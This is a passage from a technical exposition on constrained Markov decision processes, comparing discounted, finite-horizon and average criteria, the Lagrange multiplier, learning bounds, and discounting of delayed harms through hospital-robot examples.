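For a finite horizon, H/T replaces (1−γ)H. Yu and colleagues quote a lemma by Chen, Jain and Luo (2022) that if a stationary policy has the same gain from every state, its T-step total is within one bias span of T times that gain. This gives the lower bound on the best T-step reward. The best T-step policy isn't stationary, so the upper bound has to come from summing the dual inequality over the run, as in the previous section.

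### What can fail without unichain structure

The curves also converge when the process has several recurrent classes, but their limit is the best average reward achievable by drawing a policy at random at the start. A stationary policy may be unable to achieve that reward.

In the example with the locked door, the robot starts in room A, where each step costs 1 and staying earns 1. Room B has no rewards, no costs and no way back. With a budget of 1/2 per step, the best discounted policy leaves room A with probability (1−γ)/γ at each step, and the multiplier λ is 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, the robot leaves with probability 0.0101, has a normalised cost of exactly 0.5 and earns about 0.495. As γ goes to 1, the reward approaches 1/2 and λ approaches 1.

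For any γ below 1, the same policies have a long-run average reward and cost of zero, because the robot eventually leaves room A. In the limit, the probability of leaving is zero, so the robot stays in room A at twice the permitted cost. Neither these policies nor their limit comes close to an average reward of 1/2 within the budget.

The bound by Wei and colleagues allows this because it uses the largest span among deterministic policies. A robot that leaves with probability 0.0101 has a bias span of 99 for cost. Multiplying this span by 1−γ = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.99, which is larger than the difference of 0.5 between the robot's discounted and average costs. As γ goes to 1, the span grows about as fast as 1−γ shrinks, so the bound doesn't go to zero.

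The limit λ = 1 is therefore the correct multiplier only for an agent that can use non-stationary policies, as in the previous section. In a weakly communicating process, stationary policies can approach the same reward as non-stationary ones, so λ converges to the correct multiplier whether or not the agent is restricted to stationary policies. The optimal discounted policies can still converge to a useless policy, such as one in which a robot never changes rooms.

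### A fixed total budget

A hospital may instead cap the discounted total of collisions at D and keep that cap as it raises γ. The budget per step is then (1−γ)D, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. In a finite-horizon problem, the corresponding rate is D/T.

For example, suppose the robot chooses among the three options from the first example at the start of every shift, and each shift is one step. Staying parked gives no deliveries and no collisions, the slow route gives 6 deliveries and 1 collision, and the fast route gives 10 deliveries and 4 collisions. The total collision budget is 200.

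| γ | Budget per shift | Best use of the robot's discounted time | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | Always the fast route | 0 |
| 0.99 | 2 | Slow route 2/3, fast route 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | Slow route 20%, parked 80% | 6 |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | Slow route 2%, parked 98% | 6 |

The hospital has changed only γ, but the robot goes from ignoring collisions to hardly leaving its bay. The limit of 6 is the reward per collision of the first activity the robot takes up when it is otherwise parked. If it couldn't park, it would have at least one collision per shift, and no policy could meet the budget once 1/(1−γ) exceeded 200.

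The starting state can also continue to matter. If the robot that can jam starts jammed with a total budget of 0.5, its multiplier λ is 1.5 with γ = 0.9 and 1.94 with γ = 0.99, and it approaches 2 as γ approaches 1. Pushing frees the robot two steps sooner on average than waiting, so one collision gains two deliveries. This gain is available only once. Under a fixed rate, the growing total budget soon makes it irrelevant, but a total budget of 0.5 never covers even the first push. If the robot starts free with the same total budget, λ approaches 0.452.

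In a process that isn't unichain, λ may have no finite limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the robot stands in a lobby where there is nothing to deliver. It can enter a wing where it will make one delivery per step forever, but entering causes one collision. With a total budget below 1, λ is γ/(1−γ) discounted deliveries per unit of budget, which is 99 with γ = 0.99 and 999 with γ = 0.999. Under the average criterion, a single collision doesn't change the long-run collision rate, so any positive budget per step lets the robot enter, and λ is zero.

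### How large can λ be?

The Slater condition caps λ at the reward that a policy with slack gives up, divided by its slack. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy can't give up more than 1 per step. This leads to three caps that look very different:

| Criterion | Cap on λ | Slack of 0.1 per step | Slack of 2 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised discounted total, γ = 0.99 | 1/((1−γ) × slack) | 10 | 50 |
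| Unnormalised discounted total, γ = 0.999 | 1/((1−γ) × slack) | 10 | 500 |
| Finite horizon, T = 1,000 | T/slack | 10 | 500 |
| Long-run average | 1/slack | 10 | – |

The formulas in the third column differ only in units. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.1 per step is a total slack of 10, and the largest possible total reward is 100. The ratio of reward to slack is therefore 10, the same as under the average criterion. Wei and colleagues normalise their discounted totals, so their cap is also about 1/slack, apart from a small allowance for the random noise they add to the rewards.

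In the last column, the slack doesn't grow with the horizon, and the higher caps can reflect a real change in λ. For the lobby robot with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.9, λ is 99, close to its cap of 111. In a unichain process, λ stays bounded for a fixed total budget, even though the general cap keeps growing.

A cap based only on the range of the rewards is often loose. The robot that can jam has a budget of 0.05 per step and earns at most 1.8, so this cap would be 36, about 80 times the true multiplier. The cap's size matters because many learning algorithms use it to set their search range for λ.

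### How long a horizon is long enough?

Wei and colleagues use the discounted problem to find policies for the average criterion. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from these samples, then repeatedly solves a discounted problem with a penalty and adjusts λ. It returns a mixture of the policies it found.

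They choose γ according to the tolerance ε, the largest span H and a transient time B. B is an upper bound on the expected time that the process needs to reach its recurrent states. If the average cost may exceed the budget by up to ε, they set

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=\frac{16\,(B+H)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With B + H = 100 and ε = 0.1, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is 16,000 steps, and γ is 0.9999375. The difference between discounted and average values is then at most ε/16, or 0.00625, so most of the tolerance ε remains for sampling and optimisation errors.

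If the average cost may not exceed the budget at all, the setting also depends on the slack ζ:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=\frac{128\,(B+H)}{\varepsilon\,\zeta}.$$

With a slack of 0.1, the effective horizon is 1.28 million steps, 80 times as long, because the multiplier λ can be large. To be sure of meeting the limit, the algorithm uses a slightly smaller budget, and each unit of tightening lowers the reward by up to λ. In the proof, λ can be as large as 3/ζ, or 30. The algorithm must therefore keep the tightening, and every error that the tightening has to cover, to a small fraction of εζ. In this example, the adjustments to the budget total at most 0.00047, which lowers the reward by at most 0.014.

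When small violations are allowed, the proof needs no initial slack because the algorithm loosens the budget by ε/4. This creates enough slack to cap λ at 9/ε, which is 90 here.

These horizons are sufficient for the proof, and a particular process may need much less. The required samples also grow. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper bounds are

$$\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{with small violations},\qquad \frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\quad\text{with none}.$$

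For 100 states and 5 actions, the two expressions equal 5 million and 500 million. Both depend on an assumption about how much discounted values vary under every deterministic policy. The lower bounds suggest that the extra factor of 1/ζ² is unavoidable. For weakly communicating processes, every algorithm needs on the order of SAH/(ε²ζ²) samples in the worst case. For general processes, algorithms that spread their samples evenly over the state-action pairs need the full SA(B+H)/(ε²ζ²).

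### Learning in short episodes

Without a simulator, an agent has to learn while it works, so its mistakes affect its real reward and cost. Regret is the running total of the gap between the best average reward and the reward received at each step, and violation is the running total of the excess of cost over the budget. If both grow more slowly than the number of steps T, the average gap and the average excess go to zero.

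Yu and colleagues replace the long-run average with a series of finite-horizon problems. Their algorithm divides T steps into episodes of length $T^{1/3}$, so a million steps become 10,000 episodes of 100 steps. The robot isn't reset between episodes. Before each episode, the algorithm plans backwards from the episode's last step, weighting costs by the current λ and adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Afterwards it adjusts λ in the usual way, according to how far the episode's cost exceeded the limit, and keeps it between 0 and 2/slack.

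The short episodes keep λ steady. With a million steps and a slack of 0.1, λ can range from 0 to 20. The step size is 0.002 and an episode can exceed the constraint limit by at most 100, so one update changes λ by at most 0.2.

The algorithm extends earlier work by Hong and colleagues, which used a discounted approximation for problems without a budget. In their algorithm, the interval between two updates can grow until it is comparable to T. With the same step size, the change computed for λ in one update could then be as large as 2,000, a hundred times λ's whole range. This drawback comes from that algorithm's update schedule and doesn't show that discounting itself makes λ unstable. A discounted method with frequent updates might avoid it.

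Episodes have a cost of their own, because planning for an artificial end loses up to about one bias span each time. The total loss from this is of order T/L, where L is the episode length. The loss from adjusting λ only once per episode is of order $\sqrt{LT}$. For a million steps, and ignoring constants, the trade-off is as follows:

| Episode length L | Loss from artificial endings, T/L | Loss from adjusting λ, √(LT) |
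|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 |

The two losses balance at $L=T^{1/3}$, where both are $T^{2/3}$. Yu and colleagues prove regret and violation bounds of this order, up to logarithms, for linear CMDPs, whose transition probabilities are linear in known features of each state and action. The best earlier bound they cite for an efficient algorithm in this setting, by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, was of order $T^{3/4}$. For a million steps, $T^{3/4}$ is about 31,600 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. Chen, Jain and Luo had already reached $T^{2/3}$ in 2022 for small models with a separate estimate for every state and action.

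Much of the improvement comes from using the bias span. The values of two states can't differ by much more than the span, however long the episode is, so the algorithm clips estimates that differ by more. The earlier method allowed differences as large as the episode length.

The proof also uses λ to limit how much an agent can gain by violating the constraint. Such gains can make regret negative, so a bound on regret plus a penalty for violation doesn't immediately limit the violation. By strong duality, each unit of violation can gain the agent at most λ, which is no more than 1/slack, apart from smaller terms. The penalty is 2/slack per unit, so at least half of it remains after subtracting the gain, and the bound therefore limits the violation.

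### Moving the overspending into the state

In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, removed the loss from adjusting λ. Whenever λ changes, so does the reward for which the algorithm plans, and with it the value of every state. Their algorithm has no separate λ. It adds the accumulated overspending z to the state and uses the fixed reward

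$$r(s,a)+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where z′ is the overspending after the step. The function Φ is zero when z is negative. It then rises quadratically up to a threshold, and beyond the threshold it rises in a straight line with slope 2/slack.

The slope of Φ acts as a multiplier. After a million planned steps the threshold is 1,000, so with a slack of 0.1 the penalty per further unit of cost is about z/50. The penalty is 0.5 for an agent that has exceeded its budget by 25 and 10 for one that has exceeded it by 500, and it never exceeds 20. The agent can plan for these changes because it knows exactly how each action will change z. It still has to learn only the transition probabilities of the original process.

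Over a whole run, the terms in Φ cancel except for the last, so the total is the ordinary reward minus Φ at the final level of overspending. Without the $\sqrt{LT}$ loss, the episodes can be $\sqrt T$ steps long, and regret and violation are both of order $\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 after a million steps and the best possible order up to logarithms. The result covers weakly communicating processes when the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. Like the $T^{2/3}$ result, it assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists and that the algorithm is given the slack and the relevant bias spans.

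In simulations of 32,000 steps, the new algorithm had lower regret and constraint violation than the episodic one with a changing λ. The algorithm of Chen, Jain and Luo achieved negative regret by violating the constraint, and its violation grew in proportion to time.

The drawback is that the algorithm needs a lot of computation, because it plans for every level of overspending on a fine grid, which has about 4 billion levels for a million steps. The number of operations grows as $S^2A\,T^{5/2}$. This is polynomial, so the algorithm is efficient in theory, but with 10 states and 2 actions it needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations for a million steps. Whether an efficient algorithm can also achieve $\sqrt T$ for weakly communicating linear CMDPs is still open.

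## How much reward will the agent give up to prevent a cost in the far future?

The multiplier λ is the value of one more unit of budget. A designer who worries about distant harm needs to know, more specifically, how much reward the agent would give up to prevent a particular cost at a particular date. That amount depends on both when the agent gives up the reward and when the cost would occur.

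### Two exchange rates

The same-date exchange rate is how much reward at date t the agent would give up to avoid one unit of cost at date t. The present exchange rate is how much immediate reward it would give up to avoid that same unit of cost.

In a discounted problem with the same discount factor γ for reward and cost, as in the model of Chen and colleagues, one unit of cost at date t lowers the penalised total by $\lambda\gamma^t$. One unit of reward raises the total by $\gamma^t$ if it arrives at date t and by 1 if it arrives now. The agent will therefore give up at most λ units of reward at date t, or $\lambda\gamma^t$ units now, to prevent one unit of cost at date t.

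| Criterion | Same-date exchange rate | Present exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total | λ at every date | $\lambda\gamma^t$ |
| Finite horizon | λ up to step T, and no weight for later costs | λ up to step T, then 0 |
| Long-run average | None for a single cost; λ per unit of frequency for a recurring cost | The same |

With λ = 2 and γ = 0.99, the agent would give up 2 units of reward at step 500 to avoid one unit of cost at that step. But $0.99^{500}$ is about 0.0066, so it would give up only 0.013 units of reward now to avoid the same cost. Even to avoid one unit of cost at every step from 500 onwards, it would give up only 1.3 units now. If reward and cost had different discount factors, the amount of reward the agent would give up at a given step to avoid a unit of cost at that same step would also depend on the step.

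With a finite horizon, the two rates are equal up to step T. A cost at step T + 1 has no weight, even if an action at step T makes it certain.

Under the average criterion, a single cost or reward has no weight at any date, so the agent is indifferent to any trade between the two. A recurring cost does have weight, which depends on how often it recurs. With λ = 0.9, the agent would give up about 0.009 units of reward per step to prevent a cost that recurs once every 100 steps, whether it starts recurring tomorrow or after a million steps.

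All of these rates are marginal. A trade that is large compared with the budget can change λ itself.

### A cost that falls k steps later

The following example is original. At each step the agent gets an offer whose gain is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If it accepts, it collects the gain immediately and incurs one unit of cost k steps later. The budget is 0.1 per step.

Under the average criterion, the cost per step equals the fraction of offers that the agent accepts, whatever the delay k. The agent can therefore accept a tenth of the offers, and it does best to take those with gains above 0.9. A slightly larger budget would let it accept offers with gains just below 0.9, so λ is 0.9 for every k.

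Under discounting, an acceptance at step t adds $\gamma^{t+k}$ to the discounted cost. An agent that accepts a fraction p of the offers has a normalised cost of $\gamma^k p$, and setting this equal to the budget gives

$$p=\frac{0.1}{\gamma^k}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and k = 50, $\gamma^k$ is 0.605 and p is 0.165. The agent accepts gains above 1 − 0.165 = 0.835. Once the first costs arrive, it incurs 0.165 units of cost per step, 65% more than the averaging agent does.

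The multiplier follows from the offer at the threshold. Accepting that offer brings a gain of 1 − p now and a penalty of $\lambda\gamma^k$, and the agent is indifferent when the two are equal. Hence

$$\lambda=\frac{1-p}{\gamma^k}=\frac{1}{\gamma^k}-\frac{0.1}{\gamma^{2k}}.$$

For k = 50, λ is 0.835/0.605 = 1.38. The threshold itself, 0.835, is the present exchange rate for a cost 50 steps ahead.

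| Delay k | $\gamma^k$ | The agent accepts gains above | True cost per step | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.835 | 0.165 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 1.99 |
| 160 | 0.200 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 2.50 |
| 219 | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.903 | 0.87 |
| 230 | 0.099 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the delay k grows, λ first rises and then falls. A unit of discounted budget allows $y = 1/\gamma^k$ acceptances, which increases with k, but the agent also accepts worse offers, so each extra acceptance brings a smaller gain. The result is λ = y − 0.1y², which peaks at 2.5 when y = 5 and returns to zero at y = 10. With γ = 0.99, y reaches 5 near k = 160 and first exceeds 10 at k = 230. From then on, even an agent that accepts every offer has a discounted cost below 0.1 per step, so the budget no longer restricts it.

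λ alone therefore doesn't show how seriously an agent takes distant costs. With a delay of 50 steps, λ is about 50% higher for the discounting agent than for the averaging agent, but the discounting agent causes more costs. With k = 219, λ is almost the same as with no delay, but the agent accepts 90% of offers instead of 10%. To see the difference, a designer has to look at the present exchange rate for the relevant delay or the policy's undiscounted cost.

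### When the cost falls after the horizon

Now suppose the agent has 1,000 steps without discounting, a delay of 50 steps and a total budget of 100. The cost of any offer it accepts at step 950 or earlier falls within the horizon. The agent can accept 100 of the first 950 offers on average, a fraction of 0.105, so it accepts gains above 0.895, and λ is also 0.895. The costs of the last 50 offers fall after step 1,000 and don't count, so from step 951 the threshold is zero and the agent accepts every offer.

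The agent causes 150 costs in expectation, 50 of them after the end, and earns a reward of 119.7. If it had used a threshold of 0.9 throughout, it would have caused 100 costs and earned 95.

The size of this effect depends on how the delay compares with the horizon. With 10,000 steps and a budget of 1,000, still only 50 costs go uncounted, about 5% of the budget. With 100 steps and a budget of 10, the agent causes 60 costs, six times its budget. If the delay is at least as long as the horizon, the agent accepts every offer and λ is zero.

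Ignoring consequences after the end of the planning horizon is correct if nothing matters after that point. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is optimal only in the final seconds. In a hospital, the planning horizon usually ends at an ordinary moment, and the later costs still occur.

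Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, explain that controllers with a limited planning horizon typically add a terminal cost because the real system runs for longer than the plan. In the example, this cost would be the number of costs still due after step 1,000. Every acceptance would then use one unit of budget, and the agent would keep a threshold of 0.9 to the end.

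### A chance that the process ends

One reason to discount costs is that the process may stop before they occur. Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to assuming that the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so it is still running at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$. On this interpretation, a late cost counts for less only because it is less likely to happen.

The designer can then calculate γ from the expected lifetime. Reinhardt and colleagues consider a process with hourly steps that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 hours. This gives γ = $0.7^{1/175200}$, or about 0.999998. A γ of 0.99 would describe a process that lasts 100 hours on average.

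With the higher γ, chosen for the 20-year machine, the agent in the delayed-cost example accepts 24% of offers if the delay is 50 years, 60% if it is 100 years, and all of them only if it exceeds 129 years. *What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky, 1997) mentions the safe disposal of nuclear waste, whose benefits may lie at least 50 to 100 years in the future.

The argument assumes that the chance of ending is the same in every state and after every action. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a constant γ can be inaccurate when this isn't true. For example, the hospital may switch off a robot that has had too many collisions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies processes whose probability of termination depends on the accumulated cost. It adds that cost to the state and uses a discount factor that depends on it. A collision then also shortens the time the robot has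 to earn rewards, so the robot has a reason to avoid collisions even without a budget.

A designer should also avoid counting the same risk twice. If the transition probabilities already include the chance that the battery fails and the process ends, discounting for battery failure as well would give later costs too little weight.

The chance of ending may also be uncertain. Suppose the process ends at a constant rate, but the designer doesn't know the rate and describes it by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which has a mean of a/b. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the resulting probability that the process is still running at time t:

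$$\Big(1+\frac{t}{b}\Big)^{-a}.$$

With a = 1 and b = 100, the average rate of ending is 0.01 per step, about the same as with γ = 0.99. But the process is still running at step 500 with probability 1/6, about 25 times the 0.0066 under γ = 0.99. With λ = 2, the present exchange rate for a cost at step 500 rises from 0.013 to 0.33. This happens because a process that has lasted 500 steps probably has a low rate of ending, so it is more likely to survive the next step than it seemed at the start. Chichilnisky cites experiments in which people discount similarly, at a rate from one period to the next that falls as the periods become more distant.

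### Harms that outlast the agent

Even if the process does end at random, its costs may continue afterward. In the delayed-cost example with γ = 0.99 and k = 50, the process lasts 100 steps on average, and the agent accepts 16.5 offers in that time. About 10 of the resulting costs occur before the process ends, which equals the total discounted budget. The other 6.5 occur after it ends, and the discounted total leaves them out. With k = 230, the agent accepts all 100 offers, and about 90 of the costs occur after the process ends.

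If a collision damages a wall and the repair is due a year later, the hospital must pay for it whether or not the robot is still in service. If the cost is foreseeable when the agent makes the decision, the designer can record it then. An acceptance at step t then adds $\gamma^t$ to the discounted cost, however long the delay. The agent accepts gains above 0.9, and the expected number of costs is 10, including those that fall after the end.

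Discounting has the opposite effect when the constraint requires the agent to reach safety. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value for arriving safely at a base, in which an arrival after τ steps counts $\beta^\tau$ for a discount factor β. This value equals the probability of arriving safely before a random deadline. With β = 0.99, an agent that is certain to arrive safely after 50 steps scores 0.605. A lower discount factor makes an early deadline more likely, which makes a required arrival probability harder to meet but loosens a limit on late costs, because costs after the deadline don't count.

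### Opportunity cost and time preference

Economists often discount because a dollar now can be invested and so is worth more than a dollar next year, as Feinberg and Shwartz describe in *Mixed Criteria*. In Dewanto and Gallagher's account, a discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or about 1% for γ = 0.99. The interest that money can earn is a good reason to discount the hospital's costs if they are bills it must pay.

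In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit objects to extending the argument to other harms. He points out that nobody can reinvest the enjoyment of a beautiful landscape, so receiving it later involves no lost interest. The same is true of harms such as genetic deformities. Interest matters only if those responsible will compensate the victims. About $3,770 invested today at 5% a year will cover a $10,000 payment in 20 years, so a later injury is cheaper to compensate, although it is just as serious. If nobody will pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which injuries the policy caused, the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant.

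A hospital that earns money from deliveries could therefore have a good reason to discount its rewards, but no such reason to discount injuries. Reward and cost would then need different discount factors.

Some people give later events less weight simply because they are later. Feinberg and Shwartz say that discounting in the control of communication networks may reflect an "imprecise but fundamental principle" that future occurrences matter less than immediate ones. This seems harmless for a delayed data packet, but Parfit rejects the principle for serious harms to people, holding that a difference in timing is morally neutral in itself. He accepts giving less weight to harms that are less likely to happen, for instance because someone may find a remedy first. But he argues that we should do this by discounting for the probability of each harm, since many predictions don't become less reliable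 at a fixed rate per year. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the debate about the social discount rate, which governments use to compare present and future effects.

Critics of discounting sometimes exaggerate its effect. Parfit says that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, but the correct figure is about 285 million. *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 1996) values the Earth's entire output 200 years from now at a few hundred thousand dollars today, also at 5%. Discounting at that rate over 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, so an output of tens of trillions of dollars would still be worth more than a billion dollars today. The corrected numbers are still extreme, and anyone who discounts deaths at a constant 5% has to accept them.

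### Mathematical convenience

Many designers discount because it makes the problem easier to solve. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor artificial if it is part of the solution method rather than the problem. Such a factor removes the need for assumptions about reachability, guarantees that repeated Bellman updates converge to a single answer, and can reduce the random error in estimates from samples.

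The average criterion lacks some of these advantages. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes that a policy's average reward may not be a continuous function of the policy. In the earlier two-room example, the average reward jumps when the robot's probability of leaving a room drops to zero.

Most of these advantages hold for any γ below 1, so they don't help a designer choose a value. Computation is easier with low values. In one of Dewanto and Gallagher's experiments, a lower γ sped up learning but led to policies with a worse long-run average. A designer who chooses γ = 0.99 for faster training may not notice that this also changes what the budget permits. In the delayed-cost example with k = 50, it raises the true cost per step from 0.1 to 0.165.

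We can also calculate how soon an artificial γ makes future costs negligible. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, all costs from step τ onwards add at most $\gamma^\tau/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted total. With γ = 0.99, this is less than 0.01 for τ = 917. An agent with a total discounted budget of 10 that uses 9.99 before step 917 can therefore incur the maximum cost at every step from step 917 onwards and still meet its budget.

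Chichilnisky calls this property a "dictatorship of the present". A criterion has this property if, whenever it ranks one stream of outcomes above another, there is a date such that changing either stream after it can't reverse the ranking. A γ closer to 1 makes the date later but doesn't remove it.

### The complaint against averages

Chichilnisky also rejects the long-run average, which has the opposite fault of ignoring what happens to any finite number of generations. Reinhardt and colleagues similarly object, from an engineering point of view, that averaging makes a system's early behaviour irrelevant, so many different policies are optimal.

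The average criterion doesn't require the greater caution that the averaging agent showed in the delayed-cost example, where it accepted only gains above 0.9 whatever the delay. The agent could accept every offer for the first million steps, use the 0.9 threshold only afterwards, and still be optimal. It would cause a million costs in those steps instead of 100,000, but its long-run average cost would still be exactly 0.1. The agent in the example was cautious from the start because its policy was chosen to be stationary.

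The weight of a harm under averaging also depends on how the designer records it. Suppose a robot spills a chemical that makes a ward unusable for 1,000 steps. The spill has no weight, whether the designer records a single cost of 1,000 or a cost of 1 at each of those steps. If the ward stays unusable forever and the designer records a cost of 1 at every step, the spill raises the average cost by 1. Averaging can therefore give a lot of weight to permanent harms, but it gives none to a harm that ends, even if it lasts a thousand years.

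The average-reward criterion cannot distinguish between stationary policies when a process is certain to end. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if such a process stays in a final state without rewards, every stationary policy has an average reward of zero.

We can choose among policies with the same average by comparing their biases. Reinhardt and colleagues describe a criterion that adds up the differences between each step's cost and the long-run average, so that early costs count too. If we apply it to the penalised reward r − λc, a single cost counts as λ at any date. With λ = 0.9, accepting any offer below the threshold lowers this sum, so accepting everything for a million steps is no longer optimal.

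Another way is to combine the criteria. Feinberg and Shwartz review work on weighted sums of a discounted total, which represents a short-term goal, and a long-run average, which represents a long-term one. An early application was managing a state's road surfaces. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that such a sum may have no optimal policy.

The delayed-cost example shows why. Suppose there is no budget, and the agent's score is its discounted gains minus some multiple of its long-run average cost. It can accept every offer for N steps, then reject the rest. Its average cost is then zero for any finite N, and its discounted gains increase with N, so stopping later always raises its score. But if it never stops, its average cost is 1. With γ = 0.99, stopping after 848 steps brings the agent within 0.01 of the highest score it can approach, which no policy reaches.

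## What if reward and cost are discounted at different rates?

Interest is one reason to discount a hospital's deliveries but not its injuries. Feinberg and Shwartz point out that rates can also differ because some costs, such as the price of processing power, fall exponentially over time. The rate of that fall need not match the interest rate. Even so, many models, including those in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), use one discount factor for all rewards and costs.

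With a factor γ_r for reward and a factor γ_c for cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_r^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

### An exchange rate that drifts

The multiplier λ still measures how much the best discounted reward rises per unit of budget. In the penalised total, one unit of cost at date t subtracts $\lambda\gamma_c^t$, while one unit of reward at the same date adds $\gamma_r^t$. The same-date exchange rate is therefore

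$$\lambda\Big(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\Big)^t,$$

and the present exchange rate is $\lambda\gamma_c^t$. Only when the two factors are equal does the same-date rate stay at λ. With λ = 2 and γ_r = 0.99, the rates are:

| γ_c | Same-date rate at step 100 | Same-date rate at step 500 | Present rate for a cost at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 304 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 4.9 | 185 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 2 | 0.013 |
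| 0.95 | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With γ_c = 0.999, the agent would give up 185 units of reward at step 500 to avoid one unit of cost at that step, but that reward is worth only 1.2 units now. With γ_c = 0.95, almost any reward, however small, would justify a cost at step 500.

Even a slight difference between the factors matters eventually. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.991, the same-date rate doubles every 687 steps.

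Unequal discount factors also make λ depend on whether reward and cost are expressed as discounted totals or per-step rates. Converting each total to a rate means multiplying it by its own (1−γ), so λ is multiplied by (1−γ_r)/(1−γ_c), which equals 1 only when the discount factors are equal. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.999, a λ of 2 for totals becomes 20 for per-step rates.

### What the robot does with its budget

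The robot in the earlier example chooses at the start of every one-step shift whether to stay parked, take the slow route (6 deliveries, 1 collision) or take the fast route (10 deliveries, 4 collisions). It parks when its same-date rate is above 6 deliveries per collision, takes the slow route when the rate is between 4/3 and 6, and takes the fast route when the rate is below 4/3.

Let γ_r be 0.99, and let the budget be 2 collisions per shift in normalised units.

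| γ_c | Total discounted budget | λ | Best policy | Discounted deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 0.0036 | Fast for 653 shifts, one random choice, slow for 166 shifts, then parked forever | 999 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 4/3 | Fast with probability 1/3 and slow otherwise, in every shift | 733 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 3.17 | Slow for 21 shifts, one random choice, then fast forever | 923 |

A robot with γ_c = 0.999 makes its deliveries early, when they count most, and stays within its collision budget by giving up later deliveries that hardly count. It gets within one delivery of the 1,000 it could make with no budget. A robot with γ_c = 0.95 waits until its collisions hardly count toward the budget, then causes 4 per shift forever, twice the rate the budget seems to allow.

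The multipliers are a poor guide to how many collisions each robot ends up with, because λ is the exchange rate between reward and cost at date 0 only. The robot with the highest λ ends up with the most, and the one with the lowest ends up with none.

If γ_c is larger than γ_r, the same-date rate grows without limit, and the agent eventually minimises cost and uses reward only to break ties. If γ_c is smaller, the rate shrinks to zero, and the agent eventually maximises reward as though there were no budget, using cost at most to break ties.

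### Hotelling's rule

If the designer doesn't discount cost, the budget is a fixed number of collisions for all time, like a stock of ore. The same-date rate is then $\lambda/\gamma_r^t$, which grows at the interest rate $(1-\gamma_r)/\gamma_r$.

The economist Harold Hotelling derived the same path for exhaustible resources in 1931. A mine owner can sell a tonne of ore now and invest the money, or leave the ore in the ground and sell it later. If the price minus the cost of extraction were going to rise more slowly than the rate of interest, every owner would sell now, and if it were going to rise faster, every owner would wait. In a competitive market, this difference therefore rises at the rate of interest.

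Suppose the robot may have 400 collisions in total, and γ_r is 0.99. Its exchange rate starts at λ = 0.715 deliveries per collision and rises by about 1% per shift. The robot takes the fast route for 62 shifts, until the rate reaches 4/3. In the next shift it takes the fast route with probability 2/3, and it then takes the slow route for 149 shifts. By then the rate has passed 6, the budget is used up, and the robot stays parked.

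The comparison has a limit. *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule* (2009) explains that when extraction makes the remaining ore more expensive to reach, the scarcity value of the resource rises more slowly than the rate of interest, and may even fall. Something similar can happen if the robot gets slower with every collision. The price of its budget still rises at the rate of interest, but the reward from each collision must also make up for the later loss of speed. The amount needed for that need not rise, so the total reward needed to justify a collision can grow more slowly than 1% per shift.

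### Nearly optimal policies that have to change

With a single discount factor, stationary policies are always good enough. In 1994, Feinberg and Shwartz showed in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* that this fails for a sum of discounted rewards with different factors. Even with finitely many states and actions, the best score may exceed that of every stationary policy, randomised or not, by at least some fixed positive amount.

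For example, when the robot has γ_c = 0.95 and is charged 3.17 per discounted collision, always taking the fast route scores 746, the most any stationary policy can score. The policy in the table scores 796. If we impose the budget instead of the charge, the best stationary policy makes 733 deliveries, and the policy in the table makes 923.

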